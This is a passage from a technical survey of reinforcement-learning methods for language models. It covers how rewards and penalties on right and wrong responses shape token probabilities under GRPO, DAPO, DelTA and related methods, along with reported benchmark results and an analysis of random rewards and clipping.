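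Zhu and colleagues explain the success of wrong-only training using the gradient with respect to the logits. A near-certain token receives almost no penalty, so the model keeps ordinary grammar even when it appears in a wrong answer. The other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' current probabilities, which favors alternatives that were already plausible under the model. The updates stop once the model stops making the mistake. A bonus for high entropy, another common way to preserve variety, would instead raise the logit of C most in the example above, because C is the least probable.

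This explanation needs two corrections. First, a token's probability can fail to rise even when its logit does, as happened to B when C was penalized. Second, the formula differentiates the probability instead of its logarithm, so it multiplies each push by the sampled token's probability and makes penalties on rare tokens look tiny. In the objective the team trained with, the importance ratio divides by the probability at sampling time, which cancels this factor. Rare tokens therefore receive large penalties and can cause squeezing.

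Protecting confident tokens has a drawback. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), which examines problems where every sampled response is wrong, points out that confident mistakes also receive almost no gradient.

The difference between the two kinds of training is surprising, because their exact objectives are almost the same. Right-only training maximizes the total probability of correct responses to a prompt, and wrong-only training minimizes the total probability of incorrect ones. These totals add up to 1, so the exact gradients give the same update. The different results must come from finite samples, or from practical details such as clipping and the optimizer.

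Finite samples can matter on problems that the model has already solved. If all eight sampled responses are correct, wrong-only training makes no update. Right-only training raises the probability of those eight and lowers the probability of unsampled correct solutions, which can move the model toward a few favored solutions. Rewarding the common token A for a single step raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.74 and concentrates the distribution, while penalizing it lowers its probability to 0.44 and spreads the distribution out.

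### How far the wrong-only result extends

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps of training only on wrong answers. Adding rewards for correct answers at one-tenth weight prevented the decline. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) found a similar pattern with an unusual objective that trains on responses without their prompts. After 20 steps of wrong-only training, the model produced 6.5 times as many passages reflecting on its own work as before, and its accuracy rose quickly. Later, its outputs became so long that they hindered further training.

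*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support on a different task, programming problems with incomplete tests. A program that fails such a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. On CodeContests, about a fifth of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests were incorrect. The method penalizes only failures and scales the penalties by the share of the group that passed, so a group with no passing responses has no effect.

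On CodeContests, the base model solved 25.0% of problems in one attempt and 51.1% in 512 attempts. GRPO raised one-attempt accuracy to 37.2% but lowered the 512-attempt figure to 48.5%. The new method reached only 26.9% in one attempt, but 67.0% in 512. Penalties again preserved variety, and here they greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve in 512 attempts, but unlike in mathematics, they hardly improved one-attempt accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, since GRPO was also rewarding incorrect programs that passed. Wrong-only training without the scaling did worse than the new method. Xu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that a penalty doesn't specify where the probability it removes should go.

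On open-ended questions, wrong-only training performs worse than right-only training. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such questions and used a language model to judge the answers. Right-only training scored 0.783 and wrong-only training 0.544, though the wrong-only answers were more varied. When a question has many possible bad answers, ruling out a few of them gives the model little information about what a good answer looks like.

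Training may not be able to improve average accuracy without making the model worse on some prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which the same solution strategies serve many prompts. Once different strategies suit different prompts, every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. If the success rate falls on the hardest prompts, the trained model has a lower pass@$k$ than the base model at large $k$. This result is compatible with the wrong-only results on MATH, because an average over problems can rise or stay level while individual problems become harder for the model.

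### When right answers barely gain

GRPO uses rewards and penalties together, and the penalties can cancel much of the rewards' effect. To measure this, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight responses to each question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong responses. For each of these, they made one GRPO update and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the right responses. They then restored the original parameters so that updates could not accumulate across questions.

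In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the right responses to many questions gained very little probability. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right responses to a substantial share of questions became less probable. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they repeated the updates with the penalties set to zero, the right responses gained much more, in many of the affected cases several times as much. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' result from masking the wrong responses. For some questions in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, the right responses gained more with the penalties than without them.

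In the most affected groups, the wrong responses were usually nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format. In one response to a question about how many odd primes are below 30, the model listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set and answered 8 instead of 9. In another case, the DeepSeek model found the correct answer, 770, several times but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. The verifier marked the whole response wrong, so GRPO penalized the correct reasoning along with the failure to stop.

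Deng and colleagues analyzed the effect in a simplified model in which training can adjust each hidden vector at the last layer freely. As in Cheng and colleagues' account of the output layer, the influence of a penalized token $y'$ on a token $y$ in a right response depends partly on

$$(e_y-p)\cdot(e_{y'}-p')\ \times\ h\cdot h' .$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the lists of next-token probabilities at the two positions, and $h$ and $h'$ are the model's hidden vectors there. The vector $e_y$ is 1 at token $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so $e_y-p$ is the model's prediction error. If the product is positive, the penalty lowers the probability of the right response's token.

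The earlier example illustrates the first factor. Suppose a right and a wrong response reach similar contexts, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both continue with A. Their prediction errors are identical and the factor is $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.26$, so penalizing the wrong response also makes the right one less probable. If the wrong response continues with B instead, the factor is −0.44, and penalizing it makes A more probable in the right response. The same formula also covers squeezing. If the right response has B and the wrong one has C, the factor is +0.06, which matches the fall in B's probability in the table.

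Shared correct steps therefore cause much of the harm. In the question about primes, the tokens with the largest harmful influence included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are as useful in a right solution as in a wrong one. Research on DPO offers similar evidence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why preferred responses lose probability, including squeezing, and notes evidence that similarity between preferred and rejected responses may contribute most.

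To test the theory, the researchers added up these influences for each question and ranked the questions by the total. Of the ten questions with the smallest measured gains, 50% were in the ranking's top ten for the DeepSeek model and 60% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 17.5% and 21.3% for random rankings. The ranking was clearly better than chance, but about half of the most affected questions were not in its top ten. The total leaves out the theorem's terms that depend on the output layer and everything the simplified model ignores.

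A small gain for a right response isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose two right and six wrong responses share an opening phrase. The rewards and penalties on that phrase cancel, as they should, because the phrase does not distinguish right from wrong. Without the penalties, the phrase and the right responses containing it would become more probable, but the model would be no better at choosing the steps that follow. A fall in a right response's probability is more worrying. GRPO widens the gap between right and wrong responses, which can happen even when both become less probable, as long as the wrong ones fall faster.

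Accuracy after full training supports this caution. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five benchmarks when trained without penalties and 41.1% when trained with ordinary GRPO, even though leaving out the penalties usually gave right responses a larger boost in a single update.

### Penalizing fewer tokens

Deng and colleagues therefore kept the penalties but weakened them for selected tokens. They scored each token in a wrong response by its harmful influence on all the right responses in the group. To set a threshold, they computed the average influence of each right response's tokens on the group's right responses and took the lowest of these averages. They then reduced or removed the penalty for tokens in wrong responses that scored above the threshold.

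In the single-update test, removing the selected penalties increased the gain of the right responses for every question measured. Removing the same number of penalties at random increased it only modestly. This is good evidence that the score identifies tokens whose penalties limit that gain.

The evidence that the method improves accuracy is much weaker. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO in five training runs with Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, comes entirely from the AMC benchmark, where the model solved five more of the 40 problems. Its average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly. The rule for how far to weaken the penalties matters as much as whether to weaken them. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, three different rules gave averages between 40.6% and 42.7%, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. Weakening the penalties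 on all tokens in wrong responses gave an average of 40.0%.

A follow-up paper, *Token Hidden Reward*, extended the score to right responses and gave it a sign, which is positive when updating on a token makes the group's right responses more probable. Most tokens scored near zero, and a few had large scores. Right and wrong responses both contained tokens with positive scores and tokens with negative ones, so some penalties raise the probability of right responses and some rewards lower it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only the tokens with large scores gave an average of 43.3%, about the same as the 42.7% from GRPO on all tokens. The model was uncertain at most of these large-score tokens, which overlapped by around 90% with the highest-entropy tokens.

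The follow-up then changed the weights according to the sign of the score. Favoring positive scores should make the model more confident in the right answers it has found. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average to 46.8% under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Favoring negative scores should leave more room for alternatives, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model it raised pass@256 from GRPO's 72.5% to 76.7%.

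Other results fit this interpretation less well. In the smaller model, both choices improved greedy accuracy by about the same amount. With random sampling, favoring positive scores reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on contest problems from 28.6% with GRPO to 26.6%, while favoring negative scores raised it to 29.7%. The score measures the effect on right responses already in the batch. A model can become more confident in those without becoming more likely to answer correctly, because it may become less likely to give other right answers.

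*ResRL* (2026) argues that both GRPO and training on wrong responses alone penalize valid tokens that also occur in right answers. Its method compares the internal representation of a wrong response with those of right responses and penalizes only the part they don't share.

Almost-right answers can still be useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn considerably more from them than from random wrong answers, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. When a right and a wrong solution share most of their steps, comparing them isolates the mistake, but the benefit depends on the rewards and penalties canceling in the shared steps. They may cancel poorly when a group has few right responses and the wording varies widely.

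The harm can be severe in longer tasks. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), by some of the same researchers as the original study, links lazy likelihood displacement to the collapse of GRPO training in models that call a search engine while they answer. According to its theorem, the penalties do more harm when wrong responses resemble right ones or when the model gave the wrong responses a low probability. In a summary of this work, Deng and colleagues report that a simple regularization stabilized training.

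## The update as a comparison of right and wrong answers

Each parameter update combines rewards and penalties, so its effect depends on the difference between them. *DelTA* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) describes this difference geometrically to explain how a reward for a whole response changes the probabilities of individual tokens. In its account, the update works as a classifier that raises the probability of tokens whose gradients resemble those in right answers more than those in wrong answers. The paper also argues that formatting and other common patterns make this contrast less clear, and it proposes weighting tokens to make it clearer.

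The classifier follows directly from the training formulas. The argument about common patterns is harder to defend.

### From a parameter step to a classifier

The derivation starts with the DAPO objective just before the first update on a batch, when every importance ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect. At that point the gradient of a token's importance ratio equals its token gradient, and a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

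$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}g_{i,t},$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens and $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of token $t$ in response $i$.

Now separate the responses with positive advantages from those with negative ones. If the reward only distinguishes right from wrong, these are the right and wrong responses. Each side has a total weight, its mass:

$$M_+=\sum_{A_i>0}T_iA_i,\qquad M_-=\sum_{A_i<0}T_i|A_i|$$

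Dividing a side's weighted sum of token gradients by its mass gives a weighted average, the side's centroid:

$$\mu_+=\frac{1}{M_+}\sum_{A_i>0}A_i\sum_t g_{i,t},\qquad \mu_-=\frac{1}{M_-}\sum_{A_i<0}|A_i|\sum_t g_{i,t}$$

The parameter step is therefore proportional to $M_+\mu_+-M_-\mu_-$. Taking its inner product with the gradient $g_x$ of any candidate token $x$ gives the approximate change in that token's log-probability:

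$$\Delta\log p_x\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\big(M_+\,g_x\cdot\mu_+-M_-\,g_x\cdot\mu_-\big)$$

The candidate becomes more probable if its gradient aligns better with the right side's centroid than with the wrong side's, when each alignment is weighted by its side's mass. This rule is a linear discriminator, a classifier that decides by the sign of its input's inner product with a fixed vector. Here the input is the candidate's gradient and the fixed vector is the parameter step.

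This comparison uses the same first-order sum as Cheng and colleagues, with the terms regrouped. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) had also analyzed a GRPO step through inner products between token gradients. The regrouping is useful because it separates each side's content, described by its centroid, from that side's weight.

The result holds for one small step of plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the gradient before an optimizer such as Adam modifies it.

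### Whether shared patterns weaken the contrast

A centroid is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the token gradients on its side. It summarizes that side well but is calculated without considering the other side. If most tokens in right and wrong answers are routine, both centroids mostly reflect routine text. Zhang and colleagues argue that shared patterns such as formatting can therefore dominate the centroids and dilute the rarer gradients that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

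For example, suppose gradients are two-dimensional and the right response has nine formatting tokens with gradient $(1,0)$ and one distinctive token with gradient $(0,1)$. The wrong response has the same nine formatting tokens and a distinctive token with gradient $(0,-1)$. The centroids are $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.9,-0.1)$, which point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

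Yet if the two sides have equal mass, the update is proportional to

$$(0.9,\,0.1)-(0.9,\,-0.1)=(0,\,0.2).$$

The shared part cancels, leaving only the useful direction. With 99 formatting tokens on each side instead of nine, the result would be $(0,0.02)$, which is ten times shorter but points the same way. Adam would largely undo the difference in length. So shared patterns can dominate both centroids without affecting the direction of the update.

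Unequal masses change this. Suppose the wrong response is twice as long, with 18 formatting tokens and two distinctive ones. Its centroid stays where it was, but under DAPO its mass doubles:

$$(0.9,\,0.1)-2\times(0.9,\,-0.1)=(-0.9,\,0.3)$$

The update still raises the probability of the distinctive token in the right response and lowers the probability of the one in the wrong response. But it lowers the log-probability of formatting three times as much, even though formatting is equally common in both responses.

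The outcome also depends on what makes the wrong response longer. In a third case, the wrong response still has nine formatting tokens but 11 distinctive ones.

| Wrong response | Update under DAPO | Update under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |
| Twice as long, same mixture | (−0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.2) |
| Twice as long, all extra tokens distinctive | (0, 1.2) | (0.45, 0.65) |

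GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before combining responses, so right and wrong answers always have equal total weight. This cancels patterns that make up the same share of every response. DAPO adds up tokens without that first step, so it cancels patterns that occur the same number of times in every response. A box around the final answer is closer to this second kind of pattern, and under GRPO a box in a short right answer would outweigh one in a long wrong answer. Neither method cancels everything that right and wrong answers have in common.

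Cheng and colleagues give a general form of this condition. For any direction in parameter space, the components of a response's token gradients along that direction can be summed to give one total per response. The update's component along that direction is proportional to the covariance, across the group, between this total and the advantage. However common a shared pattern is, it therefore affects the update only if better and worse responses contain different amounts of it.

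*DaGRPO* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that when a token occurs in the same context in a right and a wrong response, the two contributions can cancel, so the model loses a signal for useful structure such as grammar and reasoning templates. But if right and wrong responses use a template equally often, the rewards contain no evidence for or against it. Cancellation then leaves the template's probability unchanged, which is reasonable for something the model already does well.

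### How unequal the two sides are

*EviRover* (2026), which trains a model to search the web and inspect images with tools, derives a simple formula for the imbalance under DAPO's averaging. For a group of $G$ responses,

$$M_+-M_-=G\,\operatorname{Cov}(T,A),$$

so the wrong side is heavier whenever longer responses tend to have lower advantages. In the earlier group of two right and six wrong responses, suppose the right ones have 1,000 tokens each and the wrong ones 2,000. The masses are then about 3,460 and 6,930, the same two-to-one ratio as in the example.

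Very long responses can also outweigh the others on their side of the comparison. A group with seven responses of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000 is equivalent to only 2.7 equally weighted responses, by the effective sample size that *EviRover* uses.

Whether right or wrong answers carry more weight may vary from prompt to prompt. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, cite earlier work in which both very long and very short answers to the same question were less often correct. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the stronger claim that wrong responses are much longer than right ones and give DAPO a systematic negative bias. The paper's method rescales the advantages so that they sum to zero over all tokens instead of over responses.

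The two-dimensional example leaves out the tokens that the model could have written in place of the formatting, so "bias" is probably the wrong word. Suppose the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.9. In ten visits to that position, it writes on average nine brackets and one other token. With an advantage of 1, each bracket raises the bracket's logit by 0.1 and the other token lowers it by 0.9, so the ten changes add up to zero. If both sides contain brackets and alternatives in these proportions, brackets contribute nothing to either centroid, even though one side has twice the mass.

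This is the earlier result that a token with no effect on success receives no push on average. The nine vectors $(1,0)$ describe a batch that happens to contain none of the alternatives. Such batches occur, and unequal masses make their random pushes larger, but the next batch may push the other way. Clipping and the division by total length complicate this slightly, but longer wrong answers should still mostly add noise to the probability of formatting, unless the formatting itself affects success.

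*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) arrives at a similar remedy by trying to reduce noise. It assumes that token gradients are roughly perpendicular and have similarly distributed magnitudes. Under those assumptions, the baseline that reduces noise most is the average reward weighted by response length. In the group above, this lowers the baseline from 0.25 to 0.143. Before any division by the standard deviation, each right response then has an advantage of 0.857 and each wrong one −0.143, so both masses come to 1,714. The new baseline balances the two sides without changing the average update.

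### Evidence that formatting mostly cancels

Cheng and colleagues measured what happens to shared patterns in real updates. They made two separate updates from the same starting model, one with all the responses in a batch and one with only the right ones. They then sorted the tokens by part of speech and calculated each category's share of the total rise in log-probability.

When the update used only right responses, most of the increase in probability went to symbols, determiners and other template tokens. When it used both right and wrong responses, the increase shifted toward nouns, verbs and conjunctions. The wrong responses had cancelled much of the increase for formatting tokens, as the equal-mass example predicts. The experiment used DAPO's token averaging, which does not guarantee equal masses, so substantial cancellation seems possible even when the masses are not exactly equal.

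Changing the probabilities of formatting tokens less would not help if the remaining changes were random. The researchers checked this by estimating the value of individual tokens, sampling 256 complete continuations from just after each token and 256 from just before it. In both right and wrong responses, tokens that GRPO had made more probable led to correct answers more often than tokens it had made less probable. Comparing right and wrong responses therefore provides some information about individual tokens, even though the reward contains none.

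This seems to depend on the balance between right and wrong responses. The difference in value shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all the responses in a group were right or nearly all were wrong. Training software can also upset the balance by splitting a batch into smaller updates. Responses to the same prompt may then fall into different updates, so the advantages for that prompt no longer sum to zero within each one. In an extreme test, Cheng and colleagues put right and wrong responses into separate updates, and performance dropped substantially.

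They then tried the reverse, keeping all responses to a prompt together and updating only once right and wrong responses were both well represented. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The largest gain is partly due to stability, since the ordinary run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed. The method also discards some responses to balance them, so it changes the training data as well as the masses.

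These results support a narrower version of the claim in *DelTA*. Shared patterns are a problem when an update compares right and wrong answers unevenly, but a reasonably balanced update already removes much of the patterns' influence.

### How DelTA weights tokens

DelTA changes the tokens' weights instead of the balance between the sides. It gives a token more weight if its gradient is closer to its own side's centroid than to the other side's. For a token with gradient $v$ in a right response, the score is

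$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert v-\mu_-\rVert^2-\lVert v-\mu_+\rVert^2}{\gamma_+}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a token in a wrong response, the two centroids change places. The scale $\gamma_+$ is the standard deviation of the difference in squared distances over all tokens on that side, so it adapts to the batch. A token equally far from both centroids scores 0.5.

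The formula is a softened yes-or-no decision. Without the term that rewards intermediate scores, the best score would be 1 for every token closer to its own side and 0 for every other token.

The centroids used for these scores still include all the shared tokens, so DelTA refines them once. It recalculates each centroid with every token weighted by its score as well as its advantage, then recalculates the scores from the new centroids. Finally, it converts each score to a weight,

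$$\lambda=0.8+0.4\,\alpha,$$

and divides by the average weight so that the overall scale stays the same. These weights multiply the tokens' terms in the DAPO objective. DelTA calculates them once per batch and keeps them fixed during the updates on that batch.

In the two-dimensional example with equal lengths, the initial scale is 0.12. A formatting token is equally far from both centroids and scores 0.5. The distinctive token in the right response has squared distances of 1.62 from its own centroid and 2.02 from the other, so it scores $\sigma(0.4/0.12)=0.97$. Refinement moves the centroids from $(0.9,\pm0.1)$ to about $(0.82,\pm0.18)$ and raises the distinctive token's score to almost 1. Before the final division, formatting tokens get a weight of 1.0 and distinctive tokens get 1.2.

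When the wrong response is twice as long but has the same mixture of tokens, the centroids and weights do not change. The weights change the update from $(-0.9,0.3)$ to $(-0.9,0.36)$, so formatting still moves 2.5 times as much as the distinctive token, down from three times. Even the most extreme weights that DelTA allows, 0.8 for formatting and 1.2 for the distinctive tokens, would only reduce the ratio to two. The weights shift the update in the intended direction, but not enough to correct a large imbalance in mass.

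### A shortcut for the token gradients

A full token gradient has as many components as the model has parameters, and a batch can contain millions of tokens. DelTA therefore calculates its weights from a much smaller vector,

$$v=(1-p)\,h,$$

where $p$ is the sampled token's probability and $h$ is the model's final hidden vector at that position. This is the gradient with respect to the sampled token's own row in the output layer. The update itself still changes all the parameters.

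The earlier comparison by Cheng and colleagues offers only limited support for this shortcut. They found that an output-layer update moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update, but they kept the whole output layer. DelTA keeps one row and then compares rows belonging to different tokens as if they were the same, which discards the token's identity.

The lost information matters at exactly the positions where a response can go right or wrong. Suppose a model chooses approach A with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.4. In the real output layer, the gradients for A and B point in opposite directions, because raising one probability lowers the other. DelTA's vectors for them are $0.4h$ and $0.6h$, which point in the same direction. The score can reflect the kind of context and how uncertain the model was, but it can barely reflect which approach the model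 chose.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a different vector, the sampled token's output weights minus the probability-weighted average of the output weights of the most likely tokens. With this vector, A and B do point in opposite directions. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from DelTA's 23.27% to 24.29%. A gain of one point is too small to show that this vector is better, but a score that can distinguish A from B would plausibly work better.

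### Results on mathematics

In the main experiments, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 220 steps and Qwen3-14B-Base for 300 steps on DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Each step used 128 problems, with 16 responses of up to 20,480 tokens to each, and a correct final answer earned a reward of 1. The team compared DelTA with DAPO and three other methods that change how DAPO clips, selects or weights tokens. They tested the models on seven sets of contest problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

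| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-14B-Base, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 22.95 | 35.09 |
| Best of the compared methods | 25.14 | 37.29 |
| DelTA | 28.40 | 39.91 |

DelTA had the highest score on all seven sets for both models. It also raised the average of Olmo3-7B-Base, a model from a different family, from 19.01% with plain DAPO to 22.80%. On three programming benchmarks, the average rose from 47.7% to 49.5%. Calculating the weights added 37 seconds to the first training step, about 10% of its duration.

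The researchers trained each method only once because of the cost. They repeated the whole evaluation 16 times and found a statistically significant advantage over the best competing method for both models. Those repetitions measure how much scores vary by chance when a finished model answers the test questions, but not how much the result would vary if training were repeated with different random samples.

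A smaller concern is that, for each method, the researchers tested the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that scored best on AIME 2025, which is also one of the seven test sets. Leaving AIME 2025 out of the average changes little, and DelTA still leads the best competing method by about 3.5 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger.

The comparison also used a weaker version of DAPO, without dynamic sampling, the step that replaces problems whose responses are all right or all wrong. The researchers turned this step off for every method, which kept the comparison fair, but the size of DelTA's gain over the full DAPO system is unknown. In the Qwen3-8B-Base run, DAPO's reward leveled off and then fell slightly while its responses became shorter and its entropy rose. DelTA's reward kept rising, with longer responses and lower entropy.

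### Whether the comparison explains the gain

If the discriminator theory is right, DelTA's advantage should depend on comparing the two centroids. The control experiments tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, using four of the seven sets.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 19.05 |
| DelTA | 23.27 |
| Weights from own side's centroid only | 17.94 |
| Random weights between 0.8 and 1.2 | 18.34 |
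| No refinement | 19.97 |
| Two refinements | 22.15 |
| Weights from 0.5 to 1.5 | 23.07 |

The own-side-only version gives more weight to tokens near their own centroid, whether or not they are near the other one. In the two-dimensional example, it would favor formatting tokens, whose squared distance from their own centroid is 0.02, over the distinctive token, whose squared distance is 1.62. The theory therefore predicts that this version will do worse than DAPO, and it did, by 1.1 points.

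But random weights also did worse than DAPO, by 0.7 points, even though mild random weights should have almost no effect on average. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise between training runs. The own-side-only version scored more than five points below full DelTA, which shows that DelTA's gain requires the opposite side's centroid. This result is much weaker evidence that favoring typical tokens is harmful.

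The effect of refinement is harder to explain. Removing it eliminated 3.3 points of DelTA's 4.2-point gain, although in the two-dimensional example refinement raises the distinctive token's weight only from 1.19 to 1.20. Widening the range of weights from 0.4 to 1.0 changes the update far more in that example, but it made almost no difference to the gain. Perhaps refinement matters more with real gradients, which are much less regular than those in the example. Or training runs may vary by several points, and some of DelTA's gain could be due to chance.

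In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the weights only to rank tokens, then trained with DAPO on half of the tokens. Training on the top half gave better accuracy than training on all tokens. Training on a random half performed about as well as training on all of them, so using fewer tokens does not by itself explain the gain. Training on the bottom half soon collapsed.

This is the most convincing evidence that the scores contain useful information, particularly since the top half beat full DAPO while discarding half the gradient terms. The researchers conclude that the low-scoring tokens' gradients can harm the update. They describe these tokens as shared or misleading, but the collapse suggests that the misleading ones are responsible. A token equally typical of both sides scores 0.5, and a token scores lower only if it resembles the opposite side more than its own.

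Suppose that, along the direction from the wrong centroid to the right one, half the tokens in right responses have a gradient component of 1.2 and half have −1. In wrong responses, half have −1.2 and half have 1. Subtracting the average for the wrong side from the average for the right side gives

$$0.1-(-0.1)=0.2$$

for all tokens, $1.2-(-1.2)=2.4$ for the top half, and $-1-1=-2$ for the bottom half. The full update moves slightly toward right answers, the top half moves strongly toward them and the bottom half moves strongly away. Training on the bottom half would then amount to training against the reward, and it could collapse even if the batch contained no formatting at all.

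The words with the highest and lowest average weights fit this reading. Among the highest were "scaffold", "prime", "forward" and "backward", several of which are used when transforming or checking a solution. Among the lowest were "Seat", "players", "Vander" and "Hamilton", which are mostly names and details from particular problems. The averages don't account for context, so they are only a rough guide to what DelTA does at a given position. Even so, the low-weight examples are not the formatting tokens that motivated the method.

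## Random rewards, clipping and token boundaries

Part of the change in token probabilities comes from the training procedure itself, whatever the reward. This part can be isolated by training on a reward that carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. After 300 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points when trained with true rewards.

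### What random rewards achieved

The team compared five rewards, starting from a model that scored 49.4%. They trained it with GRPO, without the penalty for moving away from the base model. For each batch, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the team used these responses for eight updates.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
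| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

The probability of a random reward had little effect on final accuracy. Even when each response had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, so that about one problem per batch provided any signal, accuracy still rose substantially.

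The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, though more slowly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards, including those based on incorrect labels. Rewards unrelated to correctness almost never helped Llama 3 (from Meta) or OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI), and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before this training. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%,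 accounting for nearly half the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

This explains why more code would help one model and not another. It doesn't explain why a coin toss would produce more code.

### Why the average update is zero

With random rewards, a response's advantage is independent of everything in the response. Without clipping, the expected contribution of a token therefore splits into two factors:

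$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho]=0,$$

because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The formula for the expected push on a logit, $p_v(Q_v-V)$, gives the same answer. Every token leads to a reward half the time, so $Q_v$ equals $V$ everywhere.

When most responses are correct, a coin toss rewards mostly correct responses but also penalizes mostly correct ones. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, a fair coin rewards six of them on average and penalizes the other six. The large share of correct responses among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why the coin toss helps.

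Each update still raises or lowers token probabilities by chance, and these changes accumulate into a random walk. They can also change entropy systematically. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model that chooses between two options. Small unclipped updates with random rewards lower the model's entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it otherwise. In either case, the updates do not favor good options over bad ones on average.

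### How clipping could favor likely tokens

Clipping breaks the symmetry from the second update on a batch onwards. With the usual limits, random rewards and penalties still cancel while a token's importance ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the penalties remain, and below 0.8 only the rewards do. If $\mu$ is the average positive part of the advantage, the expected gradient is

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho>1.2.\end{cases}$$

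Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back toward its value when the model wrote the response. This pull by itself favors neither common nor rare tokens. Clipping treats them differently because of where its limits are set.

| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Change in logit to reach it | Upper limit | Change in logit to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | −1.25 | 1.08 | impossible |
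| 0.01 | 0.008 | −0.23 | 0.012 | +0.18 |

A token with probability 0.90 can never reach its upper limit, so clipping can only push its probability up. If a token starts at 0.01, rewards stop raising its probability once it passes 0.012, but penalties still lower it. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps rare tokens from gaining much and so concentrates probability on what the model already favors, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

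The limits clipping puts on rare tokens probably matter more than the room it leaves common ones. Clipping affects a token at 0.90 only after its logit falls a long way, while a token at 0.01 reaches a limit after a small change in either direction, and the upper limit takes the smaller change. If the rare token's logit changes at random, clipping therefore cancels more rewards than penalties, and the probability the token fails to gain stays with the common tokens.

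The team tested this idea by removing clipping in three ways. One was to turn it off in the code. The other two each changed a batch size so that each batch gave only one update, which kept every ratio at 1. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training, the model wrote code more often, and accuracy improved. Without clipping, the token probabilities stayed roughly level and accuracy did not improve on average.

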